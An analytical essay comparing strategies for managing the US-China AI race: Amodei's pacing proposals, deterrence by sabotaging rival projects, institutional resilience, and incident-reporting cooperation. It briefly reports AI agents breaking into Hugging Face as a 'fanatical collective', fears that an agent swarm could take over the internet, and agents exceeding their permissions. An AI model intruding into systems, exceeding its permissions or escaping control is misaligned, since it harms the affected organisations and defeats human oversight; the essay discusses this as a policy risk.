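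Staying ahead also depends on other governments. The remote-access rule will work much better if countries such as Malaysia help enforce it. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If the two rivals ever agreed on a limit, inspectors would need to know who was using which chips, and those records could help. A United States determined to stay ahead also has a strong interest in the planned incident channel, because a frightened rival is more likely to mistake an American accident for an attack.

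### A lead first, then negotiations

Dario Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead and use it to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues for slowing because AI has been improving much faster since the summer, as it increasingly helps to build its successors, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved like a fanatical collective. He worries that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk.

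His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks do for their regulators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help because competition law may forbid some of these agreements. The United States and its allies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

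*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for the United States and rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The law would include a speed limit that might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still wants to work with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

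As Bauschard summarizes the September essay, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Three waits of 60 to 90 days would use up a lead of six to nine months if Chinese companies kept their present speed. Those companies might slow down too, because a follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader. That is a good reason to think Amodei's plan could provide more time than the size of the lead suggests.

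Chinese reactions were hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The ministry treated a private essay as American policy on the same day that Trump attacked the essay. One Chinese researcher complained that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while trying to hold it back, and another pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes *China Daily* as comparing the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

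Western critics have raised similar objections. The Decoder found "Cold War logic" in an earlier Amodei essay that presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies. The Toda Peace Institute argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, governance must extend beyond such an alliance. It wants the United Nations to start work on ways to verify limits that rivals can use even when they have little trust in each other.

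The plan's success depends on whether Beijing would accept terms while it is behind. Suppose it values winning the race at 100 points, losing it at 20, and a safe but permanent second place at 40. If it thinks it has a 30 percent chance of overtaking the United States, racing is worth 44 points, so it will refuse the deal. At 20 percent, racing is worth only 36 points, so it should accept. A bigger American lead could therefore make an agreement more likely, but only by convincing Beijing that it probably won't catch up, which a lead of six to nine months is unlikely to do.

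Beijing would also have to believe that the United States would not exploit its lead later. This is a commitment problem, because an American government with a secure lead would have less reason to honour its side of the deal.

The weaker side will sometimes sign if it gets something valuable at once, as Japan did in 1922 with the promise about Pacific bases. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to relax chip controls as China admitted inspectors. In the syndicated report that NDTV published, Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University, says China would like Washington to remove such "containment measures" if it wants cooperation on AI. By the same rough calculation as before, doubling China's compute would shorten the US lead by a little over three months, which may be a fair exchange for verified limits.

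Amodei's proposals for American companies could help with this even if his chip policy does not. Third-party evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic could give Beijing some evidence that American safety rules bind American companies, provided the evaluators could publish unfavorable findings.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In 2025 the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers will deter one another from trying to dominate through AI. A state that saw a rival nearing decisive superiority would see its own survival at risk and try to disable the rival's project, by sabotage if possible and military attack if necessary. Because every great power can expect this response, none should make an open bid for dominance. They call the result mutual assured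 AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

This strategy seeks restraint without relying on rules, trust or permission to inspect. It also benefits from large data centres being hard to hide or defend, and it accounts for what governments might do anyway. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would hope that this prospect made Washington more careful. Bauschard thinks a large American lead could convince China that it was running out of time to act, which could lead to war.

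Deterrence requires a rival to detect a bid for dominance in time and then stop it. If a state would gain 100 points from dominance and lose 30 from having its project disabled, the bid is worthwhile unless the rival would stop it more than 77 percent of the time. A rival that detected 90 percent of bids in time and stopped 80 percent of those would succeed only 72 percent of the time, too rarely to deter the bid. If the loss were 50 points, the threshold would fall to 67 percent, and the same rival would deter it. Harsher retaliation can therefore make up for poor intelligence, but it is also more likely to start a war.

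Detection is the weakest part of the strategy, because satellite images cannot show an improved algorithm. The decisive step might be a discovery that lets AI speed up its own development, and this might look like ordinary work until it was too late to respond.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because no single event in AI marks a bid for dominance as clearly as a missile launch marks an attack. Suppose one in 20 large projects is such a bid, and intelligence agencies classify both bids and ordinary projects correctly 90 percent of the time. Only about a third of the projects they flagged would be real bids, so a government that attacked every flagged project would mostly be attacking ordinary commercial work.

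Nuclear deterrence also gives states a reason to wait that the AI version lacks. A state with nuclear-armed submarines can retaliate after a first strike, so it doesn't need to act on an ambiguous warning. A state that plans to disable an AI project has to act before the project succeeds, and each month of delay increases the risk of acting too late. The strategy could therefore undermine strategic stability by pushing a worried government to attack early.

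Past sabotage gives only limited reason to think that sabotaging AI projects would work. The Stuxnet computer worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site and delayed the programme without ending it. Unlike Iran, the United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. An AI project may also be harder to set back than a centrifuge programme, because a developer can keep copies of its models elsewhere.

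Deterrence through sabotage would be safer if governments also agreed on several of the rules it is supposed to replace. They would have to tell each other which activities they considered intolerable, and have a reliable way to ask about a suspicious project before acting. They would also need to promise not to sabotage nuclear command systems or civilian services. Each side might have to leave its largest data centres exposed, much as the ABM Treaty left both superpowers open to retaliation, because burying them could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Sabotage may remain a last resort that makes governments cautious, but it is a dangerous basis for routine relations between nuclear powers.

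### Letting institutions adapt

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they question how fast it will change the world. They expect its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its abilities. They think AI may well automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence will follow. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

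Their view is not mainly about rivalry between states, but it has large consequences for it. A better model makes an army stronger only after the army has bought and tested new technology, retrained its people and changed its plans. Suppose an American model appears eight months before its Chinese equivalent, but American forces take four years to put theirs to use and Chinese forces take three. China would have the new capability four months earlier. If leaders believed this, they would have much less reason to fear a sudden shift in power, and so less reason to race, sabotage their rivals or start a preventive war. Diplomats would also have more time to negotiate.

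This argument's weak point is that some dangerous uses of AI require little change in organisations. Kapoor and his colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Breaking into a computer is checkable, because the attacker soon knows whether it has worked, while judging whether a rival is frightened or ambitious is open-ended. If they are right, AI may improve attacks much faster than it improves the judgment leaders need to respond to them. Wars also force armies to adapt quickly, as both sides in Ukraine have done with drones.

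Resilience is attractive to rivals because it seldom threatens anyone. If the United States repairs hospital software and backs up its power grid, China is no less safe. Suppose attackers can exploit a new flaw within 10 days, and hospitals take 30 days to repair it. Cutting the repair time to 12 days would shorten the dangerous period from 20 days to 2. Neither government would need the other's consent, and the repairs would also help against criminals.

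A few defensive measures could encourage attacks. A country that could withstand any cyberattack might feel freer to launch one, and Russia and China have the same worry about missile defences. Resilience would also do little against a system that nobody could control, so people who think superintelligence is near consider adaptation far too slow.

Adaptation needs fewer agreements than the other strategies, but some agreements would make it work better. American and Chinese organisations use much of the same software, so a flaw that one country finds may endanger both. The two countries would benefit from a routine way to share fixes, although their intelligence agencies have reason to keep some flaws secret to exploit them. Companies would also have to report accidents promptly and in enough detail for others to learn from them.

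### A safer race

Some analysts think the race cannot be slowed but can be made less dangerous. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that Washington could cooperate on safety without having to trust China, share its best models or slow its own development. Both countries have an interest in containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through third countries, shared software and supply chains.

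Zhang and Du recognise that even this limited cooperation has a drawback. A company or country that reports a failure makes everyone safer, but it alone faces the embarrassment, and it may show attackers a weakness. Governments could offset this drawback by protecting companies that report quickly and penalising those that hide incidents. The rules would have to apply equally in both countries, or each would suspect the other of collecting reports without providing any.

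People on opposite sides of the rivalry want similar measures, none of which requires either country to accept second place. The Fudan University scholar in Global Times proposes incident reporting, emergency channels, human control of critical systems and tests for AI agents that exceed their permissions. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes the incident hotline and calls for more testing.

The drawback is that safety measures have to keep up with the race. If they cut the chance of a serious accident with each new model by a third, but competition doubles the number of models that companies release, the expected number of accidents rises by a third. A safer race is a sensible minimum for governments that cannot agree on limits, but the case for slowing down grows stronger if dangerous systems multiply faster than safeguards improve.
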